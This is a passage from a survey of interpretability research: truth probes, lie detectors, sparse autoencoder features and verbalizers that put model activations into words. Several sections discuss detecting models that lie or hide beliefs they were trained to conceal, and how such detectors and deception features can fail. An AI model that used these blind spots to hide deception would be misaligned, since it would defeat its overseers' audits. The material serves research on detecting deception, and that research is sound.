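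Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA 30B with plain statements and their negations. The probes had a low loss, but their accuracy was only between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score when researchers label the probe's outputs true and false in whichever way gives the higher accuracy. At the last layer, the average probability was 0.97 for statements without "not" and 0.04 for statements with it. The probe had learned to detect negation, despite the adjustment that should have hidden it.

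### Truth directions and negation

Negation also caused trouble for probes trained with labels. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30B and tested them on scientific facts, then on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained further probes on all the original statements, including the unnegated facts, and on negated statements about companies. The table gives the accuracy of each kind of probe. Guessing would score about 50%.

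| Layer | Facts (%) | Negated facts (%) | Negated facts, after the extra training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

Scores below 50% suggest that the probes were responding to something that correlates with truth in ordinary statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that this may be whether two things are closely associated. Paris and France are closely associated in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false.

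Suppose that truth shifts an activation by a vector $t$ and close association shifts it by $a$. On ordinary statements the two go together, so true and false statements differ by $t+a$. On negated statements they differ by $t-a$. The dot product of these two differences is

$$(t+a)\cdot(t-a) = \lVert t\rVert^2 - \lVert a\rVert^2$$

If association has the larger effect, the result is negative, and a direction learned from ordinary statements tends to point the wrong way on negated ones. If the effects are equal, the two differences are at right angles. If truth has the larger effect, one direction can work for both kinds of statement.

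Marks and Tegmark found all three patterns in LLaMA-2-13B, using statements about which country a city is in. In early layers, true and false statements separated in opposite directions depending on whether they contained "not". In somewhat later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they aligned. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar change. Probes trained on simple facts classified those facts almost perfectly from layer 4, but misclassified nearly all negated facts in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers they worked on both. These findings are more favorable to truth directions than the 2023 results, which came from late-layer probes trained mostly on ordinary statements.

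Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction tracks how likely the text is. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlates strongly with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives to the text ($r=0.85$). For the negated versions, the correlation is −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that measured only how likely the text was would therefore do badly on negated statements.

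They then tested whether the models use the direction. To find where a model stores its judgment of a statement, they gave it a prompt that labels some statements "TRUE" or "FALSE" and ends with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. Replacing some activations with those from a run with Toronto in place of Chicago could change the label the model gave. One group of activations that affected the label was at the end of the statement, where the model has information about the whole statement. They calculated the direction as the difference between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones. Shifting activations along it led the models to treat false statements as true and true statements as false. Directions found this way had more effect than those from ordinary classifiers with similar accuracy.

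### Telling truth from its rivals

The model's task in these interventions was to judge whether statements are true, where the truth coincides with what a well-informed person would answer. It can also coincide with other things, as it did with popular opinion in the auditor's test set of capital cities. The table gives one ordinary case, then three in which the truth differs from one of these alternatives.

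| Statement and setting | True? | Would most people say it? | Does the text imply it? | Would the speaker assert it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", in a geographer's encyclopedia entry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "We use only a tenth of our brains", put to a neuroscientist whose article has just refuted it | no | perhaps | no | no |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", put to a Paris tour guide who has just read out a forged brochure | no | no | yes | no |
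| "The earth is flat", put to a flat-earther after a passage from an astronomy textbook | no | no | no | yes |

Each row after the first tests only one rival, so a probe that passes the test in the second row may still fail the one in the fourth. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with Alice are close to the fourth test, except that the speaker was only one character in the prompt.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built a large test of this kind. They had three language models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists, and had people review 8,916 of the responses. Many of the eight existing lie-detection probes they tested were unreliable, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. This comparison is the fairer one, since a probe could otherwise succeed by detecting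 the character. It is not obvious what a lie detector should report here. A model playing a flat-earther produces a falsehood, but it may be following its instructions openly and deceiving nobody.

Another test uses models trained to hide their beliefs. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used 13 such models and checked the hidden beliefs against the models' chains of thought. Across 31 models prompted to lie, four lie detectors had worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the chain of thought still reached a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

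More test cases will eliminate more rival interpretations, but Levinstein and Herrmann describe a limit. Researchers can label a statement only if they know whether it is true, so all their examples are statements that people can check. "True" and "true and easy to verify online" apply to the same statements in these examples, but they differ on statements that nobody can yet check, which an auditor would most like to ask about.

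### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief

Interpretationism doesn't require a model to have any one state that marks statements as true. Herrmann and Levinstein look for such a state because they think a model's behaviour is too limited to reveal its beliefs. One can find out which of two events a person thinks likelier by offering a dollar if one or the other occurs, but a language model cannot collect a dollar and may not want one. They also wrote in 2024 that models do no long-term planning. This is less true of recent agents, whose choices over a long task give an interpreter more to work with. Their proposal is that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards:

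- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it is consistent, and it extends to negations, combinations and rephrasings of statements.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in the way that one relies on a belief.

The accuracy and coherence requirements come from Davidson's principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, which would be closer to Lewis, but reject this because reasonableness is harder to test and explains less of a model's success. Like Davidson's principle, the accuracy requirement could miss the beliefs of a model trained on false text. They acknowledge that reasonableness may be a better standard for such a model.

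Of the four standards, accuracy has the best support. *Truth is Universal*, which responds to the problem with negation, reports a classifier that separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. But a probe for a rival property could score as well if the test statements did not distinguish that property from truth.

The evidence on coherence is mixed. Directions from the middle layers can handle "not", but coherence requires much more. For example, a representation that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Models also still have trouble with negation in their answers. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases,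 such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. Inside the models, certain components suppress the original answer and promote another, such as "Paris". If the suppression is too weak, the model will say "Madrid" even if it represents Madrid as the capital throughout. The errors are therefore better evidence that models answer incoherently than that they have incoherent beliefs.

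The evidence for uniformity looks weaker. Marks and Tegmark found that in a model with 13 billion parameters, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In a model with 70 billion, they separated in a common direction, so a more general direction may develop with size. The failures with characters and hidden beliefs are evidence against a single direction that works in every case. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. If a model tracked truth differently in each subject, they would accept that it has beliefs in some sense, though not a single representation of them.

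Use is the hardest standard to test, because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals. A model whose goal is to inform and one whose goal is to deceive both do better with true beliefs, but they write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest tests in which the goal is clear. For instance, a model might recommend an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it should recommend something else, such as a newspaper. Marks and Tegmark's interventions meet the use standard when the task is judging statements, which is much narrower than deciding what to do.

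None of these results shows one representation meeting all four standards. The standards also leave out how beliefs should change over time, which Herrmann and Levinstein set aside. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied this with coin tosses. An ideal observer who starts with no view about a coin and sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses gives the next toss a probability of heads of

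$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give an estimate of 0.5 for the chance of heads. After one more head, the first estimate rises to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51. So the same estimate can rest on very different amounts of evidence, and one can measure the difference by adding tosses and seeing how far the estimate moves.

For an ideal observer, 64 past tosses should count for as much as 64 new ones, whether they are given as a full record or as a summary of the totals. Across nine models, Li and colleagues found that a record of 64 tosses counted for as much as 20 to 53 new ones, and a summary for as much as 9 to 151. When a model first wrote out the totals in its reasoning, both counted for 58 to 67. They also added a steering vector to the activations to make models give the answer that a long record would have produced. In two models with 8 billion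 parameters, 16 new tosses undid the effect, but an unrelated passage of the same length did not. The intervention changed the models' answer without making it as resistant to new evidence as a belief based on a long record would be. Tests of truth directions that measure only a model's next answer would not detect this difference.

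## Whether the evidence settles on one set of parts and meanings

Researchers have to pick out a direction from the infinitely many in an activation space before they can ask what it represents. Every account of content so far assumes that they can. If the evidence fits several sets of parts equally well, it may also fit several sets of meanings, since one state for "blue square" has different contents from two states for "blue" and "square". Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Similarly, the parts of a network are identifiable if a method's evidence and criteria allow only one way of dividing the network up.

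### Rotating a layer

Suppose a network sends its input $x$ through a linear map $W_1$ to a layer of two neurons, and then through another linear map $W_2$ to the output. If $R$ is any rotation of the plane, $R^\top$ rotates it back, so

$$y = W_2W_1x = (W_2R^\top)(RW_1)x$$

The right-hand side describes a second network with weights $RW_1$ and $W_2R^\top$. It gives the same output as the first on every input, but its middle-layer activations are rotated.

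For example, let one neuron track temperature and the other altitude, with the values $(5,\ 10)$ on some input. If the output is twice the first plus the second, it is 20. The rotation

$$R = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\\ -0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

turns these values into $(11,\ 2)$ and the output weights $(2,\ 1)$ into $(2,\ -1)$, and $2\times 11-2$ is again 20. Each neuron in the second network tracks a mixture of temperature and altitude, so the outputs give no reason to treat single neurons as the parts of this layer. Stretching or skewing the layer would work as well, provided that the second map undoes it, so the outputs don't fix the angles between directions either.

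A non-linear function between the two maps changes this. Suppose the layer replaces negative values with zero, and another input gives $(5,\ -10)$. The first network keeps $(5,\ 0)$ and outputs 10. In the second, the rotated values are $(-5,\ -10)$, and both become zero, so the output is zero. The neurons' own axes are special because the function acts on each neuron separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) notes that some freedom remains. One can reorder the neurons along with their weights, or double what goes into a neuron and halve what comes out, but neither change affects which inputs a neuron responds to.

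A transformer's residual stream comes close to having no special axes, because layers read from it and write to it through linear maps (setting aside the rescaling steps). The hidden layer of an MLP does have special axes, which are its individual neurons, but many of these neurons still respond to several unrelated things. A layer without special axes can still have special directions, since its activations may mostly lie along a few directions at a time, and these directions rotate with the layer. Sparse autoencoders look for such directions, so we can test whether they consistently find the same ones.

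### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights.

Because features come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair the features in one autoencoder one-to-one with those in the other, making the average cosine similarity of the pairs as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this for the encoder and again for the decoder, and counted a feature as shared if it was paired with the same feature both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and autoencoders with about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine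 autoencoders for the small model, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others.

Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and a quite different label. A researcher who trained only that other autoencoder would not have found the Supreme Court feature.

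The amount of overlap depends on the method. It fell as dictionaries grew, rose with longer training, and was higher for autoencoders that penalise the sum of the weights than for those that keep only the $k$ largest. This may explain why earlier work was more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose mention overlaps above 90% for GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries trained using the sum penalty.

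Two runs may also produce different directions within the same larger structure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features were mostly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. In artificial data, where the right answer was known, different runs recovered the same subspace but divided it into different directions.

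Suppose a model arranges the days of the week in a circle. One run might produce directions near Monday and Thursday, and another directions near Tuesday and Saturday, but both pairs would span the same plane. This is the rotation problem again, confined to a plane. We can sensibly ask what the plane represents, but what any one direction in it represents may depend on the run.

### Larger dictionaries

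In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain all of a model's true features. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that cannot be divided further.

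Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by adding features from a larger one. A feature that improves the reconstruction supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it probably duplicates information already there. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary was noticeably worse at reconstructing activations where that phrase occurred.

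Larger dictionaries also split features found in smaller ones. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. But Leask and colleagues found that some features in larger dictionaries each resembled several features in smaller ones. This suggests that those features were combinations, and that features don't form a simple hierarchy in which the broad ones in small dictionaries divide into narrow ones in large dictionaries.

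They illustrate this with an example from Smith (2024), *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features can reconstruct a blue square from "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have one feature for each combination. Let $b$ and $s$ be perpendicular unit vectors for blue and square. The activation is then $b+s$. With separate features, the weights are 1 and 1, and the sparsity penalty is proportional to their sum, 2. With a single feature along $(b+s)/\sqrt{2}$, the weight is $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty is proportional to about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the combined feature, even though by assumption the model represents colour and shape separately.

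Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the 49,152-feature dictionary to see whether these were sums of simpler directions. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E, among others. GPT-4o-mini was given the labels of a feature's components and asked to pick that feature's label from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

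That is good evidence that the larger dictionary's features share components. It doesn't show that the Einstein feature is just their sum, because the components accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

Making dictionaries larger would not settle which features are right. Smith reports Leo Gao's observation that a wide enough dictionary could give every activation in the training data its own feature. Such a dictionary would be perfectly sparse and perfectly accurate, but we would learn almost nothing from it.

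### Features with exceptions

The same preference for sparsity can make a feature miss some of the cases it seems to track. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then asked it for the first letters of other words. They chose spelling because the right answers are beyond dispute. In one autoencoder, feature 6510 seemed to track words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of S-words it catches with the share of its detections that are correct, was 0.81 out of 1.

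Feature 6510 usually responded to words beginning with S, but it was not active on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe could detect its S in the activations. Feature 1085, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe's S direction as feature 6510's, but it was about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 usually was on S-words. It therefore contributed about as much of the S direction as feature 6510 usually did.

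Chanin and colleagues then switched off features one at a time. Switching off feature 1085, the feature for "short", damaged the model's answer for that word far more than switching off any other feature. When they first removed the part of feature 1085 that lay along the probe's direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect. The information that "short" starts with S had therefore moved into feature 1085. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

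As with the blue square, one combined direction can replace two features at a lower penalty, because every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four planted directions. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the feature for the more general direction stayed inactive whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on language models, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones.

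Absorption complicates the question of misrepresentation. Suppose a feature for words that start with S doesn't activate on "short". The model still has the correct information, and the exception comes from how the autoencoder divided it up. The exception therefore doesn't show that the model made a mistake, or that the feature really represents "starts with S but isn't 'short'". An auditor could make a more serious mistake if a feature for deception didn't activate during a particular kind of deception. The auditor might conclude that the model wasn't being deceptive, when a more specific feature might have absorbed that case.

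### Co-occurring concepts and dominant features

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that mixed features are often what an autoencoder ought to learn, given its objective. In their simplified model, an activation is a sum of perpendicular concept directions of length one. If each feature stands for one concept, every concept present costs one unit. Either it takes up one active feature, or the autoencoder omits it and adds one unit of squared error. On average, then,

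$$\text{active features} + \text{error} = \text{concepts present}$$

This rule does not exclude a feature that merges two concepts. When both concepts are present, the merged feature reconstructs them with one active feature and no error, for a total of 1 instead of 2. The more often two concepts occur together, the more an autoencoder gains by merging them. Requiring one concept per feature therefore increases the number of active features or worsens the reconstruction. Mencattini and colleagues also derived conditions that any good measure of mixing should satisfy, and none of the widely used measures clearly met them on real models. Scores from automatic labelling did worse than much simpler measures.

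Average scores can also hide where the mixing is. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of autoencoders and measured each feature's dominance, its share of the total activity on an input. The ten features most often active supplied a median of 7.8% of that activity, in dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features. Ten average features would supply 0.25% in the smallest dictionary. They report that the most dominant features were systematically less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. A score that counts all features equally gives these few almost no weight, though they supply a disproportionate share of the activity.

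These findings do not fit easily with the work on seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more runs had better labels, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features had most of the effect on predictions. Together, these results might suggest that the dominant features are the easiest to label. But stability, dominance and effect on predictions are different properties, and a study that measured all three on the same features would help.

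### Many circuits in one small network

Circuits raise the same problem, and in a small enough network researchers can count the alternatives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They applied the field's usual tests to every candidate explanation they could list.

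Some researchers look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the gates fitted together. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

One neuron can have two readings. Suppose it adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true".

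Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested both algorithms with interchange interventions. Across the two, 159 ways of matching an algorithm's steps to neurons passed every test, including some for each algorithm. These matches didn't depend on the unrestricted maps that can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

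In networks trained on various logic gates, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

It isn't clear how far this carries over to language models. A logic gate with two inputs has only four cases, so an explanation can easily pass the tests. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer alternatives, at least up to four gates, which suggests that more complex behaviour narrows the range of possible explanations. Some of the 85 circuits may also be equally real, if the network computes the answer in several ways and any one would be enough. In the summing neuron example, the conflict between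 OR and AND disappears if we allow the neuron to represent a number, so some of the excess explanations may come from limiting every interpretation to logic gates.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that researchers can use simplicity to choose among the remaining explanations, because one extra neuron seems like an arbitrary reason to reject an explanation. They suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out.

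### Real units, useful tools and tacit computation

Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and check that each is safe. Smith argues that this plan depends on a strong feature hypothesis, which holds that nearly all the variables a network uses are directions and that each has a single meaning people can understand on its own. Good evidence supports the weaker claim that many of these variables are directions. If the strong hypothesis is true, dictionaries should converge on one set of features as they become larger and better tuned. Smith knew of no sign of this in 2024, even in toy models.

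Williams and colleagues question whether there is one true decomposition. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is the only real one. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only if we assume that a single level must be correct. A researcher who wants to control a model's output may need a feature for dogs, while one who studies how the model tells breeds apart may need features for beagles and greyhounds.

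This is convincing for "dog" and "beagle", which can both correctly describe the same state. It is less convincing for the two XOR algorithms, since a network could compute "A or B" as an intermediate step without computing "A without B". Méloux and colleagues mention a possible precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Physicists accept this, but an auditor who asks whether a model computed a particular step wants a yes-or-no answer.

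Smith's own, more radical doubt is that some of what a network does may not depend on explicit representations. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith distinguishes these from tacit representations, which are only dispositions to act in certain ways. A chess player probably has an explicit representation of the board. But choosing a move on the inner board is as hard as choosing one on the real board, so at some point the player must respond without consulting a further representation. A network might move its knights legally because of many small circuits, none of which represents the rule. Or a chess program might prefer one move to another because of a search through thousands of positions, with no single state that holds the reason.

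If goals can be tacit too, a search for a "goal" feature could find nothing in a system that reliably pursues a goal. Many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their number of offspring, though nothing inside them need represent that aim. This matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to show that a model has no dangerous plans, but less to one who wants to find some examples, since many states may still be explicit.

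### Evidence that could decide between them

The three views lead to different expectations about the same tests.

| Test | Features are real units | Decompositions are tools | Some computation is tacit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare methods, seeds and sizes | Better methods converge | Differences persist and suit different purposes | Methods agree on some behaviour and leave the rest unexplained |
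| Predict new interventions | One set of features predicts best for every task | The best set depends on the task | For some behaviour, no set of features predicts well |
| Recover planted structure | A good method finds the planted units | Several descriptions work equally well | Methods miss computation that was planted without explicit states |

So far, the comparisons between seeds and sizes best support the second view, but the tests with planted structure weaken that conclusion. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, the autoencoder failed to separate two planted directions because one occurred only when the other did. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment with 128 planted directions, in which one common type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 active features per input and 23.4% when it kept 50. Because these methods can miss units known to exist,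 their inconsistent results on language models are weak evidence that those models have no such units. Success on planted directions also doesn't show that language models are built from directions, since the experimenters chose that structure.

Agreement also needs careful interpretation. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed. They suspect that this helps explain an earlier report of features matching across neighbouring layers. Methods that share a preference for sparsity may also agree because they produce the same error. Even full agreement about the parts would not settle what they refer to, because Putnam's permutations change what the parts refer to without changing the parts themselves.

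New interventions are a more direct test. Suppose a model has learned from many coloured shapes but never from a blue triangle. If it uses separate states for colour and shape, replacing the state for "square" with the one for "triangle" in the activation for a blue square should make the model respond sensibly to the new combination. A dictionary with features only for familiar combinations doesn't predict this. The experiment with "short" is a little like this test. A single direction for S would explain why removing that direction from feature 1085 also removed the feature's effect on spelling, which the label "short" does not explain. The intervention here favours a direction that the dictionary had divided between two features.

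The third view is the hardest to test. If no known set of features predicts some behaviour, the computation may be tacit, or it may use directions that people find hard to interpret. A reader pointed out in a comment on Smith's essay that current techniques can't distinguish these two possibilities, and Smith agreed that good experiments are hard to devise. Networks known to use a tacit procedure would help, because researchers could see what results their methods give when there is nothing explicit to find.

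In some cases, mathematicians can prove in advance that a method will recover the right units. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts. Under suitable assumptions, and if the concepts vary in enough different ways, the method recovers each concept up to reordering and rescaling, the same harmless ambiguity as for the neurons in the non-linear layer. But if every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, the method can recover only the combination, and separating the two would require new data.

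## Whether activations can be put into human words

A feature's label is usually a few words that somebody writes after seeing where the feature is active. Some researchers now skip the dictionary of features and train a language model, called a verbalizer, to take another model's activation as input and describe it in English. Such a description can state a whole proposition, which brings it closer to what Chalmers wants from a thought log. But we now have to ask both what the activation is about and whether the verbalizer's words have their ordinary meanings.

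### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers that answer questions. An oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the one whose activations it will read. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, rescaled to the same length:

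$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The researchers train the oracle on about a million examples. They know the correct answer to each because they chose the text that produced the activations. In some examples, the target has instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about the target's manner. Others are yes-or-no questions from existing classification tasks. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations, which requires no labelling.

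In the tests, the oracle had to report information that was not in the text. Other researchers had fine-tuned models to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. From these models' activations, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Its training had included no activations from fine-tuned models.

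One weakness is that the question itself hints at the answer. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can give a plausible answer without reading much from the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by around 10% in either direction. Another weakness is that researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can already answer, but auditors are usually interested in questions whose answers are unknown.

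### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed the natural language autoencoder, a method that needs no questions or answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it encodes activations and reconstructs them from the encoding, but the encoding is English text.

It has two halves. The verbalizer $V$ is a copy of the target model. The researchers insert an activation into its prompt where the vector for a word would normally go, and it writes a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor $R$ is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

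$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement because its output consists of separate words, so the error has no gradient with respect to them. It samples descriptions, and training makes the ones that lead to a low error more likely.

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

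$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Unmodified copies of the model are a bad starting point because they have never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raises to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

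The loss does not require the text to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even as the FVE went up. Besides the warm start, the researchers use a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it made after the warm start.

### If "king" meant queen

Suppose that both halves consistently swapped "king" and "queen". Let $\pi$ be the operation that exchanges the two words in a text. The swapped verbalizer writes $\pi(V(h))$, and the swapped reconstructor applies $\pi$ before it reads. Doing $\pi$ twice restores the text, so

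$$R(\pi(\pi(V(h)))) = R(V(h))$$

The reconstruction is the same for every activation, and so is the loss.

This resembles Putnam's permutations, which reinterpret names and predicates together so that every sentence keeps its truth value. But here people still read the descriptions as ordinary English, so a description that puts a queen in a text about the king of Denmark is false, and the right test could show this.

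Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not train a swapped pair, so the verdicts in the table come from reasoning about the method, not from an experiment. The first kind of swap affects only the two English words. The second makes the reconstructor treat any description of a female monarch, in any wording or language, as a description of a male one, and vice versa.

| Check | Swap of two English words | Swap of two meanings |
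|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | survives | survives |
| Warm start and KL penalty | discouraged | discouraged |
| Translation into French | exposed | survives |
| Comparison with the known text | exposed | exposed |
| Editing the description to steer the target | exposed | exposed |

Claude's summaries use "king" in the ordinary way, so a verbalizer and reconstructor that swapped "king" and "queen" would do badly during the warm start. The swap would also be hard to reach by small steps in later training. The two components would have to change together, because if the verbalizer alone began to write "queen" for kings, the reconstructor would build the wrong activation and the reward would fall.

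The KL penalty adds a direct cost. Suppose that at some point in a description the warm-started verbalizer gives "king" a probability of 0.9 and "queen" 0.01. Reversing these adds

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.9} \approx 4.0$$

to the penalty, which would otherwise be zero. But the penalty protects whatever the warm start taught, including its mistakes. If Claude's summaries tended to mention a plan where the target model had only a strong expectation about the next word, the penalty would help to preserve that error.

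Translating the descriptions can reveal a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Suppose the verbalizer writes "queen" for a king, and a translator turns this into "reine". A reconstructor that has swapped only the English words will then build the activation for a queen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, or translating them into French, lowered the FVE only slightly. This is good evidence against a widespread private code, but the test could miss a swap of two fairly rare words, which would barely affect an average over many activations.

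*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores descriptions with two reconstructors, one trained alongside the verbalizer and one independent. This might catch both swaps if the independent reconstructor learned from ordinary English. If it learned from the swapped verbalizer's descriptions, it would learn the swap too.

The comparison with known text is simpler, because researchers can check whether the passage mentions a king. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar check using word arithmetic on four open models. They added and subtracted the activations for words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the result to the verbalizer. Across about 30,000 such combinations, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected word, here "queen", when the activations came from the words'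 own positions. The subtracted word almost never appeared. Swaps throughout the vocabulary would have made these scores much lower, but an average can't rule out one swapped pair.

Steering exposes a swap because the target model was not trained with the verbalizer and reconstructor, so it still uses English words with their ordinary meanings. Suppose a swapped verbalizer writes "queen" for an activation about a king. If a researcher changes the word to "king", the swapped reconstructor will build an activation about a queen, and the target will start writing about a queen.

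Words for things that a text mentions seem well supported by evidence. There is less evidence for words that describe what the model is doing, such as "plans", "suspects" or "believes". Researchers have no passage to check these words against, and they can use steering to distinguish two of them only if the states they describe lead to different behaviour.

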